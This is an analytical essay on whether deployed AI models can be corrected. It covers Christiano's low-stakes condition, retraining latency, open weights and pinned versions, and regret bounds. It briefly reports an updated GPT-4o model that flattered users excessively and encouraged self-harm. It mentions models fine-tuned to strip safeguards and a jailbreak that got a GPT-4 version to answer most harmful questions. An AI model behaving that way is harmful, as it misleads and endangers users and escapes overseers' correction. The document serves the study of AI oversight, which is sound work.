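# AI models that cannot be corrected after release: open weights, pinned versions and the low-stakes condition

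## What is a low-stakes deployment, and which AI deployments can still be corrected?

In AI safety research, a deployment is low-stakes if any small set of the AI system's decisions matters little. Individual mistakes are then tolerable, as long as someone notices them and retrains the system before they add up. This condition holds for some AI models now in use but not for others, and the reason is often how the model was distributed rather than the model itself.

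In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025 the company published gpt-oss-120b as files that anyone could download. If the same problems had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published better files and urged people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, at more than 3 million a month.

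### Christiano's condition

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, set out the low-stakes condition in 2021. He uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what people want. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters.

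Christiano wanted to split a large problem in two. Developers need a training objective that captures what people want, even where people struggle to judge the system's work. They also need to make sure that the trained system never does anything disastrous, including in rare or unfamiliar situations. Christiano wanted to work on the objective first and to set the disasters aside in a precise way. If no single decision can do much damage, most of the remaining problem is finding a good objective. Other researchers adopted this split. When Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, asked Ziegler how his experiments might reduce the risks of advanced AI, Ziegler started with the split and credited it to Christiano.

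The argument depends mostly on retraining. In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI system to sort its incoming post. When the insurer launches a new product, letters arrive that are unlike any in the system's training data, a change researchers call distributional shift. The system sends many of these letters to the wrong desk, and a clerk spends two minutes on each one. Staff relabel the letters, the insurer retrains the system on them at the end of the week, and the errors become less common. Nobody had to foresee the new product, because the insurer retrained the system on the letters that actually arrived.

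If the insurer never retrains the model, each misdirected letter still takes up only two minutes, but the errors continue for as long as customers write about the product, so there is no longer a limit on their number. Christiano's formal version of the condition also depends on retraining, because its guarantee is meaningful only if the damage possible before retraining is small compared with everything at stake.

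The low-stakes condition rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control, because retraining would come too late. A deployment that meets the condition can still do harm, since retraining helps only if somebody can recognise a bad decision after the fact. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He argued that AI systems could still ruin such a world if people could not understand the steps.

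In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano described the low-stakes case as something like a warm-up problem and did not claim that the real world is low-stakes. He said that deployed AI systems will almost certainly be able to fail so fast that no guarantee about average behaviour can cover the harm. His example was a system that performs well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it starts killing people.

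He preferred this way of dividing the problem because it only assumes something about a system's surroundings, namely that nothing there can go badly wrong very fast. He thought that a researcher who instead assumes the system will adopt whatever objective it was trained on has assumed away much of the difficulty. How quickly people can change a running system is also a fact about its surroundings, so two deployments of the same model, with identical weights, can differ in whether they meet the condition.

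### Weights, versions and derivatives

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Most commercial models are hosted, which means the developer or a partner keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers through a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also mentions intermediate arrangements, such as gated access and access for researchers only, and treats the choice of release channel as especially important because nobody can revoke an open release.

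Hosted models come in successive versions. GPT-4o had three, dated May, August and November 2024, and the plain name "gpt-4o" pointed to whichever one OpenAI had made the default. A name that the developer can redirect in this way is called an alias. A pinned version is an exact version that a customer requests and keeps using after newer ones appear. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a guide for Claude customers, warns that "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a fixed version, whereas the older "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias.

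Customers have good reasons to pin a version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that nobody can assume a new version will behave much like the old one, and that no one can repeat experiments on a hosted model once it is withdrawn. A company that has tested its software against one version has a similar worry. Open weights solve much of this problem, because a user with enough computing power can keep running a known version. These users value open weights mainly for their permanence, which also makes a flawed copy hard to correct.

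A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. Developers can make one by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, or by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Derivatives make correction harder because repairing the original does not repair the models people have already built from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who build on open-weight models inherit those models' flaws, including weaknesses to adversarial attack. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

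### Who can change a running copy

The table lists common deployments by how much control the developer keeps, from most to least. The last column matters as much as the middle one because many customers never reconsider a model that works.

| Deployment | Who can change what runs | If the customer or owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted alias | The developer | The model changes with each new version |
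| Hosted pinned version | The developer around the weights; the customer by choosing another version | The weights stay the same until retirement |
| Version on another company's cloud | The cloud company and the customer | It depends on the cloud's policy |
| Reserved capacity | Mainly the customer, within the host's terms | The version stays until the host ends the service |
| Model on a phone | The vendor, through system updates | The model stays until an update goes in |
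| Copy on a disconnected network | The organisation that runs the network | The model stays as delivered |
| Public download | Whoever runs the copy | The model stays as downloaded |

OpenAI offers an alias called "chat-latest" that points to the model currently in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Customers who use the alias automatically receive every repair and every new flaw. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

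A developer that offers pinned versions chooses to give up part of this control. Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it releases any updated model under a new name. It does continue to change the systems around the weights, including safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content. Anthropic could therefore block a newly discovered misuse of an old version without changing the version itself. But a safety classifier would be unlikely to catch a habit of misreading tax tables, which would probably persist until the customer stopped using the version or Anthropic retired it.

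Many businesses use these same models through a cloud company, which then partly decides how and when they change versions. Microsoft gives customers of its ordinary service three options: move whenever a new default version appears, move only when the current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades, in which case the service stops working at retirement. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves the move to customers. Its *Model lifecycle* says that migration is not automatic and that requests to a model past its end date will fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Amazon also sets its own dates for most models, though it follows OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* says that Amazon's dates can differ from Anthropic's.

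Large customers often reserve computing capacity instead of sharing it. Microsoft does not upgrade reserved deployments automatically, so each customer has to migrate its own. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that some developers may be able to obtain dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its public shutdown date. The host can presumably still technically switch such a model off, but is restrained by a contract.

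Apple puts a language model on its customers' own devices and can still replace the weights. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* tells app developers that the model changes when a person updates to iOS 26.4 or iOS 27. The phone's owner decides when to install the update. An update can leave derivatives of the old model unusable. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app maker explained that each of its adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise the model) works with only one version of Apple's model, and asked for the tools to retrain them for the new system. The reply was that Apple had stopped supporting adapters.

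A model on a disconnected network can be beyond its developer's reach even if its weights are secret. The US Department of Defense has run Claude on classified military networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see the model there, has no technical ability to control it and has no "kill switch". Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and, according to Newsday, the filing was an attempt to discredit that label.

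In September 2026 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon and left the supply chain risk label in place, and the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because a developer that cannot change a delivered copy still decides what goes into the next one.

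Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot alter or recall the copies that others hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to roll back all of them. However, anyone who runs a copy has more power over it than a customer of a hosted service has over the hosted model, and can retrain it, put filters around it, replace it or delete it. The copy can therefore still be corrected by its operator, though not by its developer.

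These cases show that whether a copy can be corrected depends on its update channel, meaning a working route from someone with a repair to the running copy. The location of the weights is a poor guide. Apple has such a route to weights on millions of private phones, while Anthropic says it has none to weights it never published. Some copies of a model may be correctable when others are not. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and Microsoft also offers them as a hosted service. When Microsoft retired Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B in favour of Llama 3.3 70B, its hosted customers had to give up the older models, but people who had downloaded the same weights could keep using them.

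### Three questions about a correction

An operator can correct a running copy of a model by retraining it, replacing it, adding safeguards around it or shutting it down. A known flaw can keep causing losses if no correction exists, if the correction can't reach the copy or if the operator doesn't apply it.

To correct a model, someone must notice the flaw and prepare a fix. Flaws in open-weight models are hard to notice because, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can monitor all the copies centrally. Old hosted models may not get a fix. OpenAI uses the word "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates, so a customer who reports a fault in one should expect to be offered a newer model rather than a repair. This is a weaker remedy than the one in Christiano's argument, which assumed that the system would learn from its own past decisions. A replacement trained on other data may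 repeat the mistake or make a new one.

Technical access and contracts determine whether a correction can reach a copy of a model, but the operator's attention, costs and motives determine whether it is applied. The difference is clearest for public downloads, where a repaired model can be easy to get and still go unused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, but developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt one. Uptake, the share of running copies to which operators apply a correction, can therefore be low even when the correction is good and free. Some operators will refuse it because they removed the model's safeguards on purpose and have no reason to install a version that restores them.

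All three answers were yes in September 2026, when OpenAI found that a bug in image encoding had made two new hosted models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images. The company released the models on 22 September and fixed the bug on 25 September. It also advised affected customers to rerun their tests and retry the work, since a fix doesn't change answers a model has already given.

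Those three days roughly bound the correction latency, which is the number of decisions a system makes before people can use what they learn from one of them to change its behaviour. A hosted service has roughly one latency for all customers on the same version, whereas an open-weight model has a separate latency for each operator. If the developer publishes a fix within a day, one operator may install it the next morning, while another may never install it because they haven't heard of it.

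## What happens to the low-stakes argument when no correction comes?

If an operator never installs a repair, the correction latency is infinite. Christiano's formal argument includes latency as a number, so we can use it to work out how much worse this is than a latency of one month or two years, which we can't do with his informal version.

### Christiano's formal version

An AI system receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces an output y[t] for each. T, the horizon, is the total number of decisions. To value a single decision, Christiano supposes that the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. U[t](y) is the expected utility of that whole course of events. The stake per decision, ρ, is the largest possible gap in U[t] between two outputs at the same step. With a latency of k, developers can train on everything up to step t before the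 system makes decision t + k.

Christiano's target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. The O means that the formula gives a rate of growth and omits a constant multiplier. Under this target, a system that makes four times as many decisions may lose only twice as much utility, so its average loss per decision halves. With enough decisions, that average becomes very small.

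ρk is the most damage the system can do before it is retrained, and the guarantee is useful only if ρk is small. Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions a day and each can cost at most one cent. With monthly retraining, ρk is $30 million. Without retraining, k equals T, so ρk is the most the system could lose over its entire use.

Christiano assumed that developers have a perfect objective and can calculate U exactly, and argued that they can then reach the target. He compared a history in which an aligned system makes every decision with one in which the actual system does, by switching decisions from the aligned system to the actual one in order, one at a time. If T is 3, the actual system first makes only decision 1 and the aligned system makes the rest, which adds the gap in U[1] to the regret. Letting the actual system make decision 2 as well adds the gap in U[2], and decision 3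 adds the gap in U[3]. The total regret is the sum of these gaps.

That step reduces a question about whole histories to a question about how far the actual model's individual decisions fell short of the aligned model's on the inputs that arrived. The step doesn't involve retraining, so it also holds for a frozen model.

The next step does involve retraining. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, in the direction that would have lowered the loss (a score for how bad the outputs were). If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped as a function of the weights, with no separate dips) and the aligned model is a fixed target, the regret of SGD grows no faster than √T, whatever order the inputs arrive in. The square root comes from the choice of step size. Small steps keep the model near its poor starting point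 for a long time, while large steps adjust it too much to the latest example. The best compromise keeps the regret from each problem at around √T. Christiano worked through the case k = 1 and thought that longer latencies were basically the same.

The theorem covers a sequence of models, each updated on earlier inputs, so it gives no guarantee for a frozen model, whose weights stay the same. The only bound left is the trivial one that T decisions can't lose more than ρT.

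### Does the learning step hold for neural networks?

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, even with regular retraining, because their losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this and offered a looser argument. He argued that SGD's failure to find the best model hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so he proposed comparing the system with the best model that training can find. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this explanation provides most of what the regret bound needs.

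His comparison suits a developer choosing between two models. An operator who could have given the work to people would rather know how much the model loses compared with those people, and the argument puts no limit on that loss.

Later theory supports Christiano in special cases. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound for deep networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, where the loss is nearly convex. But the networks must be enormously wide. The required width grows as the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so doubling that number multiplies the width by about 69 billion. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) gets an average regret that falls as 1/√T without convexity, but it assumes that the learner has a procedure that solves the non-convex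 problem offline. For neural networks, that assumption is close to what Christiano wanted to show.

Christiano said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it, and that the ones he knew of did not. Some experiments now contradict it, at least for a single network that developers keep training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they learned little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. Researchers call this decline a loss of plasticity.

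Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation and measured after each round how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became slower to learn it. The slowdown began later in larger models, but according to the fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays it by only about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a measurable slowdown after 1.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training.

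These results are evidence against updating one network forever, but much weaker evidence against correction in general. The effect in the language models was fairly small, and Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a few little-used units. Developers can also avoid the problem altogether by discarding the old network and training another from scratch, which Dohare and colleagues report is the usual way to add substantial new data. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. It also takes longer than a small update, so developers who choose it get more reliable learning but a longer latency.

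### How much delay the bound can bear

A guarantee of at most ρk√T is useful only if it is lower than ρT, the largest possible loss. Ignoring constants, that requires k to be less than √T. Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions a day and T is a trillion decisions, or about 27 years of use. Then k must be less than one million decisions, which the system makes in about 14 minutes. With monthly retraining, k is 3 billion, and Christiano's target is 3,000 times the largest possible loss. The target would fall below that loss only after about 250 million years of use.

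Research on online learning with delayed feedback gives a tighter formula, ρ√(kT). *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that shows why. If feedback takes about k decisions to arrive, the method runs k separate learners in turn, so that each handles every kth decision. By a learner's next turn, the feedback on its previous decision has arrived, so there is no delay for that learner. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about √(T/k), so their total regret is about k√(T/k), which equals √(kT).

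Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009), in *Slow Learners are Fast*, had earlier proved the same rate for a single learner that applies its updates late. Their proof requires T to be at least k², which the example above does not satisfy. Joulani and colleagues' result covers the example because it requires only that the horizon be longer than the delay.

No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Langford and colleagues imagine an opponent who sends the same input k times in a row, so that the learner cannot respond until the run is over and makes each mistake k times. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) describes this as slowing learning by a factor of k. Similar runs can occur without an opponent, as when the insurer in the earlier example launches its new product and the same kind of unfamiliar letter arrives every day until staff retrain the system.

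As a share of the trivial loss, the tighter bound is √(k/T), or one divided by the square root of the number of latency periods in the horizon. Over a trillion decisions, monthly correction gives 333 periods and a bound of 5.5%. Correction after 24 months gives fewer than 14 periods and a bound of 27%. With no correction there is only one period, and the bound is 100%.

| Time until correction | k | Christiano's target, relative to ρT | Tighter bound, relative to ρT | Same, if inputs come from an unchanging source |
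|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10⁸ | 100 times | 1% | 0.01% |
| One month | 3 × 10⁹ | 3,000 times | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 73,000 times | 27% | 7.3% |
| Never | 10¹² | 1 million times | 100% | 100% |

These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts. They leave out constants, and they allow for every decision carrying the full stake ρ and for inputs arriving in the worst order. A frozen model that errs once in a million decisions will lose far less than 100% of ρT. The 100% means only that the argument from learning no longer gives any reason to expect a smaller loss. That reason has to come from other evidence, such as tests of how often the model errs.

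The last column of the table assumes milder conditions, in which each input is an independent draw from a source that never changes. Joulani and colleagues found that delay then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, so the total is roughly √T + k. But an unchanging source has no distributional shift, which was the main reason to retrain. Langford and colleagues point out that e-mails and search terms vary with holidays, political events and the time of day, so they can't be treated as independent draws.

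The standard bound compares the learner with one fixed target. *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a more pessimistic bound by letting the best behaviour change over time. If P is the total distance that the best setting moves, the paper's best method has a regret of order √(kT(P + 1)), so a P of 3 doubles the bound compared with a fixed target. Delay and change therefore make each other worse, and a model that stays in use for many years is likely to face a lot of both.

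### Errors of a frozen model

For a frozen model, a more useful calculation starts from its error rate. Let ε be the share of decisions that the model gets wrong and an aligned system would get right, and let N be the total number of decisions its copies ever make. The expected number of these errors is εN, and the expected loss is at most ρεN. This treats ε as constant, although it may well rise as the world comes to differ from the training data.

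A retrained system can have such a term too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside a company is safe. The argument requires training to continue during deployment. The training method still leaves a small share of wrong outputs, ε′, so the paper gives the regret as O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term grows in direct proportion to use, however often the developer retrains. Retraining does remove mistakes that the training process can recognise, whereas a frozen model keeps those as well.

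The number of errors therefore depends on how long people go on using the model. Suppose use starts at 100 million decisions a day and halves every 180 days. The total over the model's lifetime is then 10⁸ × 180 / ln 2, or about 26 billion decisions. If the model errs once in a million decisions, it makes about 26,000 errors, even if nobody ever corrects or deletes a copy.

The total number of errors stays finite only because use of the model falls fast enough. The table shows how many errors the same model would make if its use declined differently. In the table, t is the model's age in days.

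| Daily use, starting at 100 million decisions | Errors in 10 years | Errors in 100 years | Is there a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 180 days | 26,000 | 26,000 | Yes, 26,000 |
| Falls as 1/(1 + t/180)² | 17,000 | 18,000 | Yes, 18,000 |
| Falls as 1/(1 + t/180) | 55,000 | 96,000 | No |
| Halves every 180 days, then levels off at 1 million a day | 28,000 | 61,000 | No |
| Never falls | 365,000 | 3.65 million | No |

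For curves that fall smoothly, like those in the second and third rows, the total number of errors has a limit if use drops by some fixed factor greater than two each time the model's age doubles. If use drops by half or less, the total grows without limit, though perhaps slowly. A small group of permanent users also removes the limit. In the fourth row, use levels off at 1% of its starting level and produces one error a day. At that rate, it would take about 71 years to match the 26,000 errors from the period of decline.

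A late correction prevents few errors if people abandon the model quickly. On the same curve, where use halves every 180 days, the model makes about 26,000 errors if it is never repaired and about 2,800 if every operator installs a repair after 30 days. If they install it after 24 months instead, the model has already made 24,400 errors, and the repair prevents only 6% of the total. A repair that late would prevent a much larger share of the errors for a model that stays popular.

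Some harms require several errors together. Buhl and colleagues compare Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, with the number of bad actions they expect in one run of their research system. If the system takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs once in a million, the expected number is 0.01, which is reassuring even if Z is only 5. But they warn that the argument works only if runs are isolated, since otherwise errors could accumulate across runs. They therefore propose resetting the whole data centre after each run. They also require an effective way to update multiple copies of the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot reset the machines on which other people run copies, or update those copies.

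### Rare disasters

The number of errors is a poor measure of the risk from a model that almost never errs but could do enormous damage when it does. If each decision has a chance p of disaster, the chance of getting through N decisions without one is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. If p is one in 100 billion, then over the example's 26 billion decisions pN is 0.26 and the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. To lower that chance to 1%, p would have to be about 4 in 10 trillion.

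Testing could hardly establish figures this small. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 100 billion, a tester would need about 300 billion realistic trials without a disaster, more than ten times the number of decisions the model makes in its lifetime. At the one-in-a-quadrillion rate in Christiano's example, the same pattern of use would carry a risk of about 1 in 39,000. That risk is low for one model, but it grows in proportion to use.

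The 23% is calculated as if every decision carried the same chance of disaster, whatever happened before. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make others fail too. For a given p, this clustering lowers the chance of any disaster but makes the disaster larger if one happens. If a thousand copies make the same mistake on the same morning, it may be more accurate to treat that as one decision with a very large ρ, in which case the deployment may not have been low-stakes to begin with.

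Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain why standard regret bounds don't help here. A √T bound allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average loss per decision goes to zero. That is acceptable only if people can recover from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and aim for the total shortfall compared with a human mentor to approach zero as the horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same measure and goal.

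Plaut and colleagues studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, such a learner either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often over time while its total shortfall also goes to zero. A frozen model could still ask a person for help, but its weights would not store the answer. Unless its operator stored the answers somewhere else, it would have to keep asking at the same rate.

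Correction can reduce the risk of a disaster only if someone notices the flaw beforehand, perhaps through a near miss. If a near miss led every operator to repair the model after 30 days, the chance of disaster in that time would be about 2.8% instead of 23%. If a disaster is the first sign of the flaw, correction can prevent only further disasters.

### Is a good average enough?

Benefits also grow with N, so it may seem unfair to count only the errors over a model's whole life. If each decision is worth one cent to the operator, each error costs someone $100, and one decision in a million is an error, the 26 billion decisions produce about $260 million in benefits and $2.6 million in losses. Both would double if use doubled, and the deployment would still be well worth having. Regret would grow too, but it only measures how much better an aligned system would have done, and such a system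 may not be available.

This objection is largely right about small errors. When the stakes are low, only average performance matters, and a frozen model can perform well on average. So errors that add up without limit are not enough to make a deployment unacceptable. But without correction, an operator loses the assurance that average performance will stay good. In the example, losses would overtake benefits if the error rate rose a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Developers can bring a rising error rate back down by retraining the system, but the operator of a frozen model can only put up with it, add safeguards or stop using the model.

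Operators may also have little reason to stop. In the example, the operator earns the cent, and somebody else may bear the $100 loss. If the error rate rose above one in 10,000, the deployment would do more harm than good overall, but the operator would still profit.

The objection is much weaker for disasters. If each decision brings a benefit of one cent and a one in 100 billion chance of disaster, a disaster that costs $1 billion cancels out the whole benefit, and a costlier one makes the average negative. Few operators could know whether their average was positive or negative, because nearly all of them would see years of steady benefits and no disaster. And if the harm is irreparable, as in the cases that Plaut and colleagues consider, later benefits can't make up for it.

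### Does replacement count as correction?

Another objection is that it doesn't matter whether any particular copy changes, because people move to newer models. Newer models would then correct the mistakes of older ones across AI use as a whole, even if every model were frozen at release. The industry already works much like this. Dohare and colleagues note that developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so even a customer who always uses the latest hosted version gets corrections by replacement. People moving to newer models may be why use halves every 180 days in the examples above.

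How far replacement helps depends on how many people stay behind. Let s be the share of all decisions that frozen copies make, and suppose that developers correct the rest every month. In the worst case the frozen copies lose everything at stake in their share, and the corrected ones lose 5.5% of theirs. The overall bound, as a share of ρT, is

(1 − s)√(k/T) + s.

The bound rises from 5.5% to 6.4% if s is 1%, and to 14.9% if s is 10%. When s is about 5%, the frozen copies contribute as much to the bound as all the others together. A longer horizon reduces the contribution of the other copies but not that of the frozen ones, so the average loss goes to zero only if s does.

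Error rates give a less extreme comparison. Suppose frozen copies err once in a million decisions and current models once in 100 million. When frozen copies make 1% of all decisions, they account for half of all errors, and at 10% they account for 92%. As new models improve, the frozen copies' share of the remaining errors grows. Still, even with frozen copies making 10% of decisions, the overall error rate is about a ninth of what it would be if they made all of them.

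The replacement objection is strong for the average quality of AI decisions, provided that newer models make fewer mistakes and s keeps falling. It is weaker for disasters, because their likelihood depends on how many decisions frozen copies make, not on the frozen share of all decisions. If total AI use doubles every year while the frozen share halves, frozen copies make the same number of decisions each year and carry the same risk, even though their share soon looks negligible.

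Frozen copies can also make a small share of decisions overall but a large share in a particular area, partly because some operators keep an old model for behaviour that its developer later corrected. If frozen copies make 1% of all decisions but most of the decisions in one kind of fraud, the second share is the one that matters to the victims. Likewise, if an insurer sorts all its post with a model that it never updates, s is 100% for its customers, however quickly others update their models.

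## How long do pinned versions stay in use, and can they still be corrected?

Some frozen copies keep running only because customers prefer them. Customers of a hosted service pin a version by putting its exact name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", in every request. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft stops changing a model's weights once it considers the model ready for production. It keeps patching the software that runs the model, but says these patches don't affect the outputs.

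Changing a pin is usually a programmer's job. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About 94% of those changes were to source code, because developers had written the model's name there. The edits are typically small, with a median of six added lines for software that only sends prompts. But somebody has to notice that the edit is needed and trust the new version to do the same work.

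### Why customers pin

Developers write prompts, the instructions sent with each request, by trial and error against a particular version of a model. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that prompts written for other models might not work with it immediately, because it follows instructions more closely and infers less of what the user left unsaid. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of Tursio, a search tool for businesses, added new prompts for newer models and built a set of tests for later model changes.

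Fine-tuning makes moving to another version harder, because the extra training applies to only one set of weights and the customer has to repeat it on the replacement. In the 62 fine-tuned cases in Kim's sample, the median move added 693 lines of code. When OpenAI announced a large batch of shutdowns in April 2026, one customer objected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting their fine-tuned models.

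Researchers pin versions so that others can repeat their work. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review that found over 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of the models in those studies were ChatGPT or related OpenAI models. If a study pinned one of these models, others can repeat it only while OpenAI serves that version.

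Some organisations have to approve a version before they use it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud companies and the US Department of Defense run security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before the department approves it for operational use. A new version has to pass these tests even if it only fixes a flaw in the old one, so the flawed version can stay in use for longer.

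### Can leaving a model unchanged be safer?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that updates can make a model worse. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped working through the problem in steps and answered that almost every number was not prime. Half of the numbers were prime, so this habit alone gives a score of about 50%, and the drop is better evidence that GPT-4's habits changed than that it lost the ability to identify primes.

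Small changes in format also mattered. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, and sent the answers straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put extra quotation marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed. Software built around the March version would have broken even though the June version wrote better code.

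The same update made GPT-4 harder to misuse. Chen and colleagues placed 100 questions that a model should refuse inside a popular jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safeguards. The March version answered 78% of them directly, and the June version answered 31%. Customers who pinned the March version kept its handling of primes and code, but also its weakness to the jailbreak. They could keep using it for three years, until OpenAI shut it down on 26 March 2026.

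More recent models show a similar mixture. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, repeating each one 50 times because a model's answers can vary. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score in hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, with results improving on 17% of the questions and getting worse on 6%. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when small formatting errors were allowed.

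Most customers would probably see fewer changes than this, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' success varied and rejected several popular ones on which the models nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

Whether a customer benefits from an update like the one in mathematics depends on how much harm each error does. If the changes are of similar size and every error is equally harmful, a customer who gains on 17 questions and loses on 6 is clearly better off. If a new error does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as an old one, the customer is worse off. New errors often do more harm at first. The clerks in the earlier insurer example know which letters the current version tends to misdirect and can look out for them, but nobody knows yet which letters the next version will misdirect.

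The errors an update introduces are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families, using six benchmarks. The new model's confidence helped predict errors in multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions worked better for code and harder mathematics. Customers who want to know what an update will break therefore have to test it on their own work.

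Staying on a pinned version avoids the errors that an update adds, but it also keeps the errors that the update would fix, and these can be more numerous. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result is relevant. With one of the prompts tested, Llama 3.1 made errors on 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly, while Llama 3 made errors on 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 judged correctly.

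This evidence supports delaying an update by days or weeks much better than it supports staying on one version for years. A customer who waited a week before adopting GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 would have avoided its image-encoding bug and could have used the week for testing. Once the customer has tested a new version and knows its errors, further delay brings little benefit and means missing more of the improvements in later versions. Security weaknesses make long delays worse, because attackers can keep using a jailbreak they know works.

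### Service lives and notice

Ordinary customers can use a version only until its host retires it. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's deprecation lists. Service life is counted from the date in the version's name, which can be a few weeks before the public release.

| Version | Date in name | Notice given | Retirement | Length of notice | Service life |
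|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days | 40 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
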